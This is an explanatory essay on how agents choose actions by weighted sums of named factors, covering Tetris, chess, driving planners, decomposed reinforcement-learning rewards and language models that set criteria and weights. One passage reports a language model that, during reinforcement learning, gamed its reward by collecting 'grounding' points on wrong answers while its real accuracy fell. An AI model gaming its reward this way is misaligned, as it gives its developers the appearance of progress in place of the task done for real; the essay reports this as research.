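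Multiplying the factors does solve the soup problem. If the score is speed times condition, spilled soup gets 0 however fast it arrives. But the reader can no longer separate the factors' contributions. The balanced route's 0.20 can't be split into a speed part and a safety part, because setting either factor to zero makes the whole score zero. Ordinary weights also have no effect, because multiplying every speed score by 5 multiplies every product by 5 and changes no decision. A designer who wants speed to count for more has to raise it to a power instead, and few readers can easily judge the effect of an exponent.

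A designer can keep the sum and add an *interaction factor*, a new factor computed from two of the old ones. The formula 6 × condition + 4 × (speed × condition) reproduces the customer's values exactly. But it gives speed no weight of its own, so anyone who looked up speed in the list of weights would wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter, when it decides between any two deliveries that arrive intact. A reader also has to understand every pair of factors the designer uses, and the number of possible pairs grows from three with three factors to 45 with ten.

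In the last row of the table, each route's score is the score of its worst factor. This method is a version of Tchebycheff scalarization. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) uses a weighted form of it to find fair decision rules that a weighted sum misses. A single factor determines each action's score, so the explanation is short, but improvements in any other factor make no difference unless the designer adds a tie-break.

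Finally, the agent can use different weights in different circumstances, such as one set for dry streets and another for ice. Stockfish's old handcrafted evaluation had separate middlegame and endgame values for many of its factors and blended them according to how many pieces remained. Every decision is still a sum, which a person can check if they know which weights applied and why.

### Tetris, where the sum does well

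In Tetris, a player packs falling pieces into a grid, and each completed row disappears. The usual program scores every possible placement of the current piece with a weighted sum and takes the best. Algorta and Şimşek (2019), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, collected the results:

| How the weights were set | Year | Average lines cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, two factors, smaller grid | 1996 | 30 |
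| By hand, six factors | reported 2003 | 660,000 |
| Automated search, the same six factors | 2006 | 350,000 |
| Automated search, further factors added | 2009 | 35,000,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, further factors added | 2013 | 51,000,000 |

The hand-made program was the work of Pierre Dellacherie, who called himself an average Tetris player and tuned the weights by trial and error. Its rule is

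total = −4 × holes − wells − row transitions − column transitions − landing height + eroded cells

This Tetris agent was the best artificial player until 2008. Holes are covered gaps, wells are narrow shafts, and transitions count the changes between full and empty squares along a row or column. The eroded cells factor raises the score when a piece clears rows that it helped to fill. A reader can see immediately that making one new hole lowers the score as much as landing the piece four rows higher.

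Algorta and Şimşek warn that small differences between versions of the game cause very large differences in scores. Dellacherie's program ran under a stricter rule for when the game ends, so its score of 660,000 understates how well it played. In 2009, Boumaza's automated search found weights very close to Dellacherie's, and a program using them cleared 35 million lines. The table therefore shows more reliably that an agent using a weighted sum can play this game extremely well than how much each improvement helped.

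A weighted sum works in Tetris partly because most of the choices are easy. Şimşek and colleagues (2016), in *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris*, found that a player can usually choose well without a good set of weights. The typical piece has 17 possible placements. Removing every placement that another one matched or beat on all factors (*simple dominance*) left a median of three. Applying *cumulative dominance*, which requires knowing only the order of the weights, reduced the median to one.

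The delivery robot shows how cumulative dominance works. Suppose all we know is that safety has the largest weight, speed the next and battery the smallest. Compared with the road, the footpath scores 0.5 higher on safety, 0.4 lower on speed and 0.1 higher on battery. Adding these differences up in order of weight gives running totals of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. None is negative, so the footpath beats the road under any weights in that order. With weights of 8, 5 and 2, its lead is

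(8 − 5) × 0.5 + (5 − 2) × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.2

which matches the gap between 10.9 and 8.7 in the original table. Every bracket is positive or zero whenever the weights are in order, so the lead can't be negative. The same test fails to separate the footpath from waiting. That choice really does depend on the numbers.

Şimşek and colleagues also found that *noncompensation* was common in Tetris. This means that the most heavily weighted factor on which two placements differ determines the choice between them, and the remaining factors can't reverse it. Where these conditions hold, an explanation can be very short, because the order of the weights is enough to justify the choice, without their sizes. A high score is also weak evidence that the weights are right, since many other weights would have led to the same moves.

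A change to the scoring can remove this advantage. Many versions of Tetris give a bonus for clearing four rows at once, which requires a deep well beside nearly full rows. Whether a well helps or harms then depends on the rows next to it, so additive independence fails. Algorta and Şimşek think a linear evaluation is probably not the best choice for versions with this bonus.

### Driving and chess

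Driving has more of these conflicts, and designers have mostly responded by combining a sum with other rules. The nuPlan challenge of 2023 tested driving programs in simulations built from recorded traffic. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues won it with the planner described in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). The planner combines five target speeds with three sideways positions to make 15 candidate paths, simulates each for four seconds, and takes the path with the highest score. The score is a weighted average of measures such as progress, comfort and time to collision, multiplied by terms that can fall to zero if the car causes a crash or leaves the road. More progress can therefore make up for less comfort, but neither can make up for a crash.

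On a standard set of scenarios, this planner scored 92 out of 100 when the other cars reacted to it and 93 when they replayed their recorded movements. A plain car-following rule scored 77 and 76. The winning entry also had a small neural network, which adjusted only the later part of the path. One reason for caution is that the planner chose its paths using nearly the same measures the organisers used to score them.

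Neural planners have since caught up in some conditions. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 90 for its network on the standard scenarios with replayed traffic, against 93 for the 2023 planner. On a set of deliberately hard scenarios, the network led by 76 to 65 with replayed traffic but trailed by 69 to 75 when the other cars reacted. The best results came from adding a step that shifts the network's path in various ways and scores the variants, which raised the standard result to 94. The 2023 planner's weakness may therefore lie in its list of actions as much as in its sum. Its fifteen paths all follow the lane, so the list leaves out many manoeuvres that the planner can't choose whatever its weights are.

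In chess, neural networks have replaced the weighted sum. Stockfish's developers added one in version 12, in September 2020, and announced that it would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11. The engine kept its handcrafted evaluation for lopsided positions until version 16.1. Neural networks probably won out because the worth of a chess piece depends so heavily on where the other pieces stand. Shannon's formula gives the same value to a bishop behind its own pawns and a bishop on an open diagonal, and programmers spent decades adding factors to capture such differences. The result in chess isn't enough to establish whether capable systems in general have to give up readable factors, which remains disputed.

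### Learned rules and learned regions

An agent can learn interaction factors without a designer specifying them. *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns a short list of if-then rules for each action. Every rule whose conditions hold adds its weight to that action's total, which estimates the reward that will follow. The agent takes the action with the highest total. A rule can require several conditions at once, so it can capture an interaction. But the weights differ from action to action, so no single number gives the agent's weight on a factor such as speed.

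The rules nearly matched DQN, a standard method that uses a neural network, in Mountain Car but did much worse in Taxi. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, ten rules per action scored −147.7 and DQN scored −147.5. In Taxi, where the agent collects and delivers passengers on a grid, the rules scored −21.5, DQN 3.3 and a simple lookup table 10.6. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor result in Taxi to the fixed number of rules. But more rules didn't always help in Mountain Car, where ten per action earned a better reward than 20 or 50, although 50 reached the goal most often.

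Even short rules are easy to misread. One rule in Yang and colleagues' blackjack agent subtracts 0.538 from the value of sticking when the dealer shows 9 or more and the player has 20 or less. They read it as a hint that a player with 20 might do better to draw another card. But the same rule covers much weaker hands, and it shows only that sticking is worth less against a strong dealer. Drawing on 20 may be worth even less, so the reader has to compare the totals for both actions before concluding anything from one rule.

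Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, used simulated robots to test the idea of a separate sum for each region. Their agent has a small set of linear formulas that turn readings such as joint positions into motor commands, and it uses exactly one of them at each moment. It is related to the weighted-sum agent, but it computes a command directly instead of ranking a list of actions. Across a set of control tasks, an ordinary neural network scored 0.87, and this much simpler agent scored only slightly lower, with 0.81 for eight formulas and 0.85 for 64. An ordinary network of the common type is also piecewise linear, but Wabartha and Pineau found that even a small one used about 950 different formulas in 1,000 steps.

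With so few formulas, people could recognise what some of them did. In a maze, the agent alternated between two formulas to walk straight and between two others to turn. But a neural network chooses which formula to use, and nobody can interpret how it chooses. A sensor with a coefficient of zero in the current formula may still be why the agent is using that formula. In harder mazes, the simplified agents also needed more training than the ordinary network and failed more often.

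### When the sum is a reward

Designers also use weighted sums as rewards for training neural networks. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes linear sums as by far the most popular way to combine several objectives in sequential decisions. Training on such a sum can also miss balanced options. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) points out this problem in language models and addresses it by varying the weights during training. Replacing the sum with a curved function should in principle make the balanced options reachable, but *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explored several such functions and documents how they failed in practice.

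Compensation is a more immediate danger, because training reinforces whatever earns the most points. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a language model to answer questions by searching a collection of texts. The reward added points for a correct answer and for "grounding", which measured how much of the answer came from the retrieved passages. It subtracted points for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. A wrong answer could still earn points for grounding and avoid every penalty.

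The model learned to do just that. After 500 training steps, it answered about 26.8% of questions held back from training exactly right. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9%, even though the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the limit on answer length was the cause and doubled it, but the run collapsed again.

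Verma's repair was to multiply. If F is the correctness score, from 0 to 1, and E is the sum of the other terms, the new reward is

F + F × σ(F) × E

where σ(F) = 1 / (1 + e^−F). Suppose E is 0.5. A completely wrong answer used to earn 0.5 and now earns nothing, while a completely right one earns 1 + 0.73 × 0.5 = 1.37. Verma chose a smooth function over an all-or-nothing switch so that a partly right answer would still gain something from good searching. The multiplication turns off the penalties as well, however, so a wrong answer after twenty pointless searches now costs the model no more than a wrong answer after one.

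Verma concludes from follow-up runs that the multiplication improves learning but is not what prevents collapse. This is a milder conclusion than the earlier collapse suggests. A run with the plain sum did not collapse, though it did worse than the repaired version and declined over time. A run that rewarded only correctness did collapse, with the model making a large number of useless searches.

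These experiments used the weighted sum to train a network, not to choose the model's searches, so the weights can't explain any particular search. A weighted-sum agent can have a similar problem, as the characters in The Sims did with the Joy Booth. But a designer can see from the table of contributions which advertised needs made the booth score highest, whereas Verma discovered the problem only by testing the model on questions outside its training.

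## Agents that must weigh long-run consequences

So far, we have scored each of the delivery robot's actions by itself, but much of an action's value can come from what happens afterward. Suppose the robot can take an alley or a street. The alley is faster, but it ends at a busy crossing where the robot must either dash across or wait. The table gives the points for each step, with the weights already multiplied in.

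| Step | Action | Speed | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Alley | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| First | Street | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second, after the alley | Dash | 5 | −10 | −5 |
| Second, after the alley | Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, after the street | Carry on | 3 | −1 | 2 |

A robot that looks only at the first step takes the alley, which earns 3 points to the street's 2. Over both steps, however, the street earns 4 points and the alley at most 3. Shannon's chess machine dealt with such cases by searching ahead. When there are too many possible futures to search, an agent can learn to forecast and use the forecasts as its factor scores.

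### Reward, discounting and action values

The points in the table above are the robot's rewards, and in reinforcement learning later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ for the next, and so on. If γ is 0.9, ten points at the next step are worth 9 now, and ten points ten steps away are worth about 3.5.

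The *action value* Q(s, a) is the discounted total that the agent can expect, on average, if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. An agent that knows these values takes the action with the highest one. Saulières gives the standard rule for learning them, called Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

After each step, the agent adds the reward it just received to the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new situation s′. It then moves its old estimate part of the way towards this sum, and α sets how far. In large problems, a neural network computes Q.

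With γ at 0.9, the street is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 and the alley 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 3.0, so the robot takes the street. But nobody can tell from 3.8 and 3.0 whether speed or safety made the difference.

### Splitting the value into named parts

*Reward decomposition* recovers that information. Suppose the reward at every step is a sum of named parts, R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ. Writing E for the average over everything that might happen, c for a part and t for a step,

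Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σ_c R_c,ₜ] = Σ_c E[Σₜ γᵗ R_c,ₜ] = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The middle step only changes the order of addition. It is valid if every part uses the same discount factor and every forecast is for the same future behaviour. For the robot, this gives

| Action | Speed forecast | Safety forecast | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alley | 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 4.0 | −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Street | 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 | 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 | 3.8 |

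The street scores higher on both factors, although the alley is faster at first. The robot still picks the option with the highest total of named contributions, but the names now mean something different. "Speed" is now the discounted speed points that the robot will collect if it keeps behaving as it does. If its behaviour at the crossing changes, the alley's scores change too, even though the alley is the same.

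In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues used such forecasts to examine agents that land a simulated spacecraft. The reward included a penalty for crashing, a bonus for landing, and "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning. The agents landed safely, but the shaping rewards for velocity and distance to the pad dominated their decisions, even close to the ground, where crashing should have mattered most. A designer would have had trouble noticing this from the totals alone.

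### Forecasts that do not add up

Training each part separately with the ordinary Q-learning rule can lead the robot to choose the worse route. The speed forecast is calculated as if the robot will dash at the crossing, because dashing is best for speed, while the safety forecast is calculated as if it will wait. The alley gets 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5 for speed and −1 for safety. The total of 7.5 is higher than the street's 3.8, so the robot takes the alley, but it can't get 7.5 because it can't cross both quickly and safely. At the crossing, dashing is worth −5 and waiting is worth 0, so the robot waits and ends up with 3.0.

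In general,

Σ_c max Q_c(s, a) ≥ max Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

where each maximum is over the actions. The two sides are equal only if a single action is best for every part. The error therefore arises when the factors conflict, which is also when people most want an explanation. According to *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Russell and Zimdars named this problem the "illusion of control".

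Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent can get stuck if it adds up forecasts that each assume it will pursue a different part's goal. Suppose an agent can stay put or move to one of two goals, each worth 1 point, and reaching either goal ends the task. A point earned one step later counts as 0.9. If the agent stays put, each part forecasts that it will reach that part's goal at the next step, so staying is worth 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, while moving to a goal is worth only 1. These values are the same at every step, so the agent never moves. Random tie-breaking doesn't help, because staying always scores higher.

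They found the same behaviour in a maze game in which a character collects fruit and avoids ghosts. With γ at 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. With γ at 0.4, which reduces the weight of later rewards, it played almost perfectly. But a fruit five steps away then counts for only about 1% of its value, and a little random noise in the rewards spoiled the agent's play.

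The error also produces false explanations. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent this way in a small grid world with gold and treasure. The agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points and pushed against a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, but after pushing the wall the agent could still fetch gold elsewhere, so the gold forecast raised the score for pushing. Anyone reading the forecasts would have concluded that the agent was about to collect gold, but it never did.

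### One policy for every part

Russell and Zimdars (2003) described both the problem and a remedy in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each part of the reward has its own learner, which sends its action values to a central arbitrator, and the arbitrator picks the action with the highest total. The learners use Sarsa, a rule that updates each value using the action the agent actually takes next, even if another action would be better for that part. The values then all refer to the same behaviour, so they can be added together, and the agent as a whole learns the best policy.

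Sarsa is an *on-policy* method, so it learns the value of the agent's behaviour during training, including the random moves the agent makes to find out what actions do. Suppose the robot picks at random 10% of the time while it trains, and so dashes at the crossing 5% of the time. The safety forecast for the alley becomes −1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × (−10) = −1.45. After training, the robot stops exploring and never dashes, but its forecast still includes 0.45 points of danger from dashing.

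Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a strategy-game agent for *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, a study of 124 people. The agent's reward had six named parts, including damage to friendly forts. After training, the agent appeared to attack friendly units only when it had no other option, but it often predicted heavy friendly losses even for attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues called this "paranoia" and traced it to random attacks on friends during training.

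Exploring less does not solve the problem. As Juozapaitis and colleagues point out, an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions that the agent rejects, and it learns those by trying them. They instead update every part with the action that has the highest sum, even when the agent has just made a random move. The three rules differ only in which next action a′ they use when they move Q_c(s, a) towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′):

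| Rule | Next action used in the update | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate maximisation | Best for that part alone | Dash for speed, wait for safety |
| Sarsa | The one the agent takes, random moves included | Usually wait, sometimes dash |
| Decomposed Q-learning | Best for the sum | Wait |

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the third rule leads to the best policy and to the correct value for each part. The proof covers agents that store their values in a table, not those that use neural networks. They also tested the rule in the grid world, where they could calculate the true values. The errors of their neural network version and of the Sarsa version fell almost to zero, while the errors of separate maximisation remained large. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes another method, RD², that also uses the best action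 for the sum.

Splitting a task can make learning much easier because each part needs only a little of the situation as input, such as the character's position and one fruit. The remedy can reduce this benefit because the best action for the sum depends on all the fruit and all the ghosts. Laroche and colleagues proved that their version of the remedy finds the best policy if every part receives the whole situation as input. They had no such guarantee for partial inputs, although their version still learned to play the maze game almost perfectly with them.

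### Three designs

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a design meant to speed up learning, not to explain decisions. The architecture learns a separate forecast for each part of the reward and takes the action with the highest sum. The basic version maximises each forecast separately, and van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy is generally not the best one.

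Their program for the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man gives every pellet, fruit and ghost a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the sooner Ms. Pac-Man would reach it by moving at random. The program multiplies the score by 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 200 for a fruit, 1,000 for a ghost that she can eat and −1,000 for one that can kill her, then adds up the products for each action. It averaged 25,304 points from the game's usual start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program.

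This is very nearly a weighted-sum agent, and its forecasts fit in lookup tables, so they don't need a neural network. But there are close to 1,800 tables and the game has more than 150 objects, so a person could understand any one contribution but could not work out a move by hand. The forecasts can validly be added because they all assume random movement, but their sum is the value of moving at random, which is not what the program does. Laroche and colleagues note that such forecasts make an agent too cautious near danger. For example, it would not cross a bridge, because someone moving at random might fall off.

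The weights also failed at the end of each level. With only a few pellets left, a move that raised a pellet's score by 0.5 added 5 to the sum, but raising a ghost's score by just 0.006 subtracted 6. The program therefore avoided distant ghosts and didn't finish the level. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the points part of the sum to between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost weight to −10. According to Laroche and colleagues, the rescaling depends on how much is left to eat. A pellet's effective weight therefore changes during the game, and a reader who knows only the figure of 10 will misjudge the trade-off. The final program also added a bonus for actions it had rarely tried, so the sum included a term unrelated to points or danger.

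*Successor features* keep the forecasts separate from the weights. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start with a reward that is a weighted sum of features, w₁φ₁ + … + wₙφₙ. If ψᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total of feature i that the agent can expect under a given policy, then

Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + … + wₙψₙ(s, a)

by the same derivation as before. The ψs are factor scores and the ws are weights, so a designer can change a weight and immediately recalculate the value of every action under the old policy.

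The new values may still lead to a poor choice. Suppose the delivery company cuts the weight on safety to a quarter. Under the old forecasts, the alley is now worth 4 − 0.25 = 3.75 and the street 4.7 − 0.225 = 4.475, so the robot still chooses the street. But dashing at the crossing is now worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, which makes the alley worth 3.75 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 6.0. The old forecasts leave this out because they were made for a robot that waits at the crossing.

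Barreto and colleagues deal with this by storing forecasts for several policies and choosing the action with the highest value under any of them. If the forecasts are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one. A robot that had also stored a policy of dashing would find the 6.0.

A designer can supply the features, or the agent can learn them from data. Learned features may not have names, and they then pose the same problem as reading 17 and reading 42 in the sensor formula. Even when the features have names, a neural network may produce the forecasts, and the formula does not explain how the network does so.

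The third design, *embedded self-prediction*, is for tasks in which a weighted sum of the forecasts isn't good enough. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, use one network to forecast named features under the agent's own policy and a second, the combining network, to turn these forecasts into an action value. The features need not be parts of the reward. In Tug of War, a game Lin and colleagues built inside StarCraft II, the features include the damage each type of unit will do to each base.

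If the combining function is linear, it has fixed weights, as usual. Otherwise the agent has no single list of weights, but Lin and colleagues can calculate weights for any two actions that exactly account for the difference between their values. Suppose the combining network has learned to multiply speed by the condition of the soup. Route A has forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5, and route B has 0.3 and 1.0, so A wins by 0.45 to 0.30. The method moves in a straight line from B's forecasts to A's and averages how strongly the output responds to each factor along the way. This gives weights of 0.75 for speed and 0.6 for condition:

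0.75 × (0.9 − 0.3) + 0.6 × (0.5 − 1.0) = 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15

However, A's speed gets a weight of only 0.35 when A is compared with a third route at 0.3 and 0.2. Each set of weights applies only to its own comparison.

In two standard control tasks, agents with this design did as well as ordinary networks, and with 17 features the Tug of War agent won nearly every game. A network of the same shape that was not trained on the named features failed to learn. Lin and colleagues also checked the forecasts by simulating what happened after each action, and the errors were small by the end of training.

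The forecasts also helped to find mistakes. One agent had to balance a pole on a cart without leaving the track. It pushed left near the right edge, mainly because of its position, but it also pushed left near the left edge, because it gave too much weight to keeping the pole upright. In Tug of War, an agent lost a base to an attack after adding only one building to its defence. The comparison showed that it expected a stronger defence to help, but expected to gain more from doing damage elsewhere. Lin and colleagues think this was probably because its training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack.

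The table compares the three designs.

| Design | Numbers with names | Part that remains unexplained | Behaviour behind the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward architecture | The forecast for each part of the reward, and any multipliers | The forecasting network (lookup tables in Ms. Pac-Man) | Best for each part alone, or random in Ms. Pac-Man |
| Successor features | The weights and forecasts, if the features have names | The forecasting network, and the features if the agent learns them | One known policy |
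| Embedded self-prediction | The forecasts | The forecasting network and the combining network | The agent's own policy |

### Splitting existing reward code

All three designs have to be in place before training, but *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with an already trained agent. It gives the agent's reward code to a language model, GPT-4.1, which identifies the meaningful parts of the reward and rewrites the code to return each one separately. It then runs the agent forward in a simulator from the situation in question and records how much of each part the agent collects and when.

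Their example is an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at target levels. Its reward at each step is

−(100e₁² + 100e₂² + d²)

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two levels and d is the change in the pump settings, all on normalised scales. This splits naturally into accuracy in tank 1, accuracy in tank 2 and smooth control. In one case, the forecasts showed that the agent would first correct the level in tank 2 and only later reduce both errors together.

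Kim and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 matched 90 example questions to the right type of explanation with 96.6% to 97.5% accuracy. This figure doesn't measure how often it split a reward correctly. A designer can check a split by adding up the parts over many recorded steps and comparing the sum with the original reward. This would reveal a missing term but not swapped names, because the sum would be the same if the model had labelled tank 1's error as tank 2's.

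The method also leaves the agent unchanged. A neural network still sets the pump voltages directly, without comparing sums of named factors. The forecasts therefore describe the likely consequences of the network's choice, and an engineer needs another method to find out how the network arrived at a voltage.

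## Language models that supply the criteria, scores and weights

Kim and colleagues had a language model name the parts of a reward that a programmer had already written. Other designers have the model supply everything that goes into a weighted sum. Suppose the delivery company has no accident records for a new street. It describes the street to a language model, then asks which factors matter, how much weight each deserves and how well each action scores. As before, the agent takes the action with the highest total. Researchers in this area usually call the factors criteria.

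| Step | What a reader can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| List the criteria | Their names and definitions | Why the model listed these and left out others |
| Weight them | The ratings or comparisons | How the model arrived at them |
| Score the options | A score for every option on every criterion, perhaps with a written reason | How the model got from the description to the score |
| Add up | The whole calculation, if ordinary code does it | Nothing, if code does it. If the model does it, whether the answer came from the sum |

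*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (Jansen and Pehlke, 2025) applies this idea to Question-Option-Criteria analysis, an older method for documenting design decisions. Several language-model agents play different stakeholders, and each proposes options and criteria. After duplicates are merged, the agents weight the criteria and score the options, and the option with the highest weighted sum is chosen. Jansen and Pehlke call the line between the model's hidden computation and the open arithmetic above it the "Explainability Barrier", and want to move as many steps as possible above it. Because the agents' judgements are numbers, a program can also look for outliers among them and work out which criterion influenced the result most.

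The reasoning behind a designer's guess at a safety score is as hidden as the reasoning behind a language model's. But a designer usually sets the weights once, whereas a model can supply new ones for every decision. It might give safety a weight of 8 on Monday and 6 on Tuesday, for two streets with almost the same description. Each decision would still be a weighted sum, but the agent would have no fixed weights for the company to publish. The company can avoid this by storing one set of weights and using the model only for scores.

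### How comparisons become weights

People often find it easier to say which of two criteria matters more than to give each one a weight. The *analytic hierarchy process*, which Thomas Saaty published in 1980, turns such comparisons into weights. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026) has language models carry out the whole method.

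Each answer is a number from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme difference in importance). Suppose a model judges safety to be twice as important as speed and 5 times as important as battery, and speed to be 3 times as important as battery. The reverse comparisons are the reciprocals, so battery gets 1/5 against safety.

| | Safety | Speed | Battery | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.581 |
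| Speed | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.309 |
| Battery | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.110 |

To get the weights, divide each number by the sum of its column, then average the results along each row. For safety,

(1/1.7 + 2/3.33 + 5/9) / 3 = (0.588 + 0.600 + 0.556) / 3 = 0.581

With the robot's original scores, the footpath now gets 0.74, waiting 0.71 and the road 0.57, so the robot still takes the footpath. In the full method, the model also compares the three actions in pairs under each criterion, and the same arithmetic turns those nine answers into scores.

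The three answers about importance don't quite fit together. If safety is 2 times as important as speed, and speed 3 times as important as battery, then safety should be 6 times as important as battery, but the model answered 5. The *consistency ratio* measures such mismatches. For each row, multiply each comparison by the weight of its column's criterion, add up, and divide by the row's own weight. The results here are 3.006, 3.004 and 3.001. Their average, λ, would be exactly 3 if the answers fitted perfectly. With n criteria,

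consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1) = (3.004 − 3) / 2 = 0.002
consistency ratio = 0.002 / 0.58 = 0.003

The 0.58 is the typical index for random answers about three criteria. Users of the method normally accept a ratio of up to 0.1.

Han and colleagues illustrate the method with answers from a group of law students, but these answers fail this test. The students rated one criterion 5 times as important as a second, and the second 5 times as important as a third. To be fully consistent, they would have had to rate the first 25 times as important as the third, but the scale stops at 9. They answered 7, which gives a consistency ratio of about 0.16, and even a 9 would have given about 0.10. A high ratio can therefore come from the scale as well as from inconsistent judgement.

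A low ratio shows only that the answers agree with one another. If the model reversed every comparison, battery would get the largest weight and the answers would be just as consistent. The method's questions are also about importance in general and don't mention each factor's swing from worst to best, so the weights may not suit the scales of the scores.

### A test on legal questions

Han and colleagues built their test from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. One question asks what type of trademark "Salt" is for packages of sodium chloride (the answer is "generic"). Pairs of law students listed criteria for such questions, compared them and calculated weights. An expert had trained the students, but Han and colleagues had to discard 12 of the 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent. This left 60 questions of four kinds.

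In the baseline, each language model saw a few worked examples and answered directly. The other versions used the analytic hierarchy process, carried out in one prompt, in three successive prompts, by a team of agents with fixed roles, or by a team that a coordinating agent assembled. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Version | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
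|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 68.3 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| One prompt | 66.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 | 78.3 |
| Three prompts | 43.3 | 43.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Team with fixed roles | 36.7 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Team set up by a coordinator | – | – | 65.0 | 81.7 |

The three open models did worse with every version of the method than without it, and Mistral lost as much as 32 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 81.7% with the best version, a gain of five questions out of 60, which could be due to chance. Almost all of the gain came from questions about which part of a judgment a paragraph belongs to, where accuracy rose from 47% to 80%. Its accuracy on trademark questions fell from 73% to 67%. When Han and colleagues compared the models' answers with the students' answers instead of LegalBench's, GPT-4o-mini did better with a single prompt (80.0%) than with the coordinated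 team (69.3%).

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones may follow a long procedure more reliably. Han and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 rank ten universities. The results were again mixed, since the method moved each model's ranking closer to one published ranking and further from another.

Han and colleagues also had another language model judge which version's criteria were closer to the students'. For GPT-4o-mini, the three-prompt version's criteria were rated closer on 40 of 75 questions and the one-prompt version's on 13, but the one-prompt version gave more right answers. Sensible-looking criteria are therefore weak evidence that the decision is sound.

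### Agents that play stakeholders

Jansen and Pehlke use agents with different roles so that each stakeholder's priorities enter the sum. Boresta and colleagues tested whether agents keep such priorities when they discuss them. Three agents, all running the small model Qwen3.5-4B, played the intake desk, the care provider and the scheduler of an outpatient clinic. On a scale from 1 to 9, each agent rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime. Each agent's weights were its three ratings divided by their sum.

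The first ratings changed in the expected direction. When the description of the clinic showed longer waits, the rating for waiting rose by an average of 0.59 points, and when it showed more overtime, the rating for overtime rose by 2.51. In all 12 combinations of agent and clinic condition, the agent gave more weight to the criterion that matched its role than the other agents did.

The agents then saw one another's ratings and revised their own over three rounds. They exchanged only ratings in one version and also exchanged written arguments in the other. Boresta and colleagues compared both versions with a rule that uses no language model and moves each agent's ratings 35% of the way towards the team's average each round.

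| | First ratings | Ratings exchanged | Ratings and arguments exchanged | Averaging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to longer waits | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Response to more overtime | 2.51 | 0.98 | 1.27 | 2.51 |
| Role priority clearly present (of 12) | 12 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Role priority clearly reversed (of 12) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The averaging rule is bound to do well here, because it never changes the team's average or the order of the agents' ratings. The comparison still shows that discussion lost information that averaging would have kept. Discussion also did not reliably produce agreement. When overtime was high, the agents' weights were further apart after three rounds than at the start. The agents' written arguments rarely mentioned what had changed in the clinic. When waits were longer, only 9% of valid turns referred to the waiting time.

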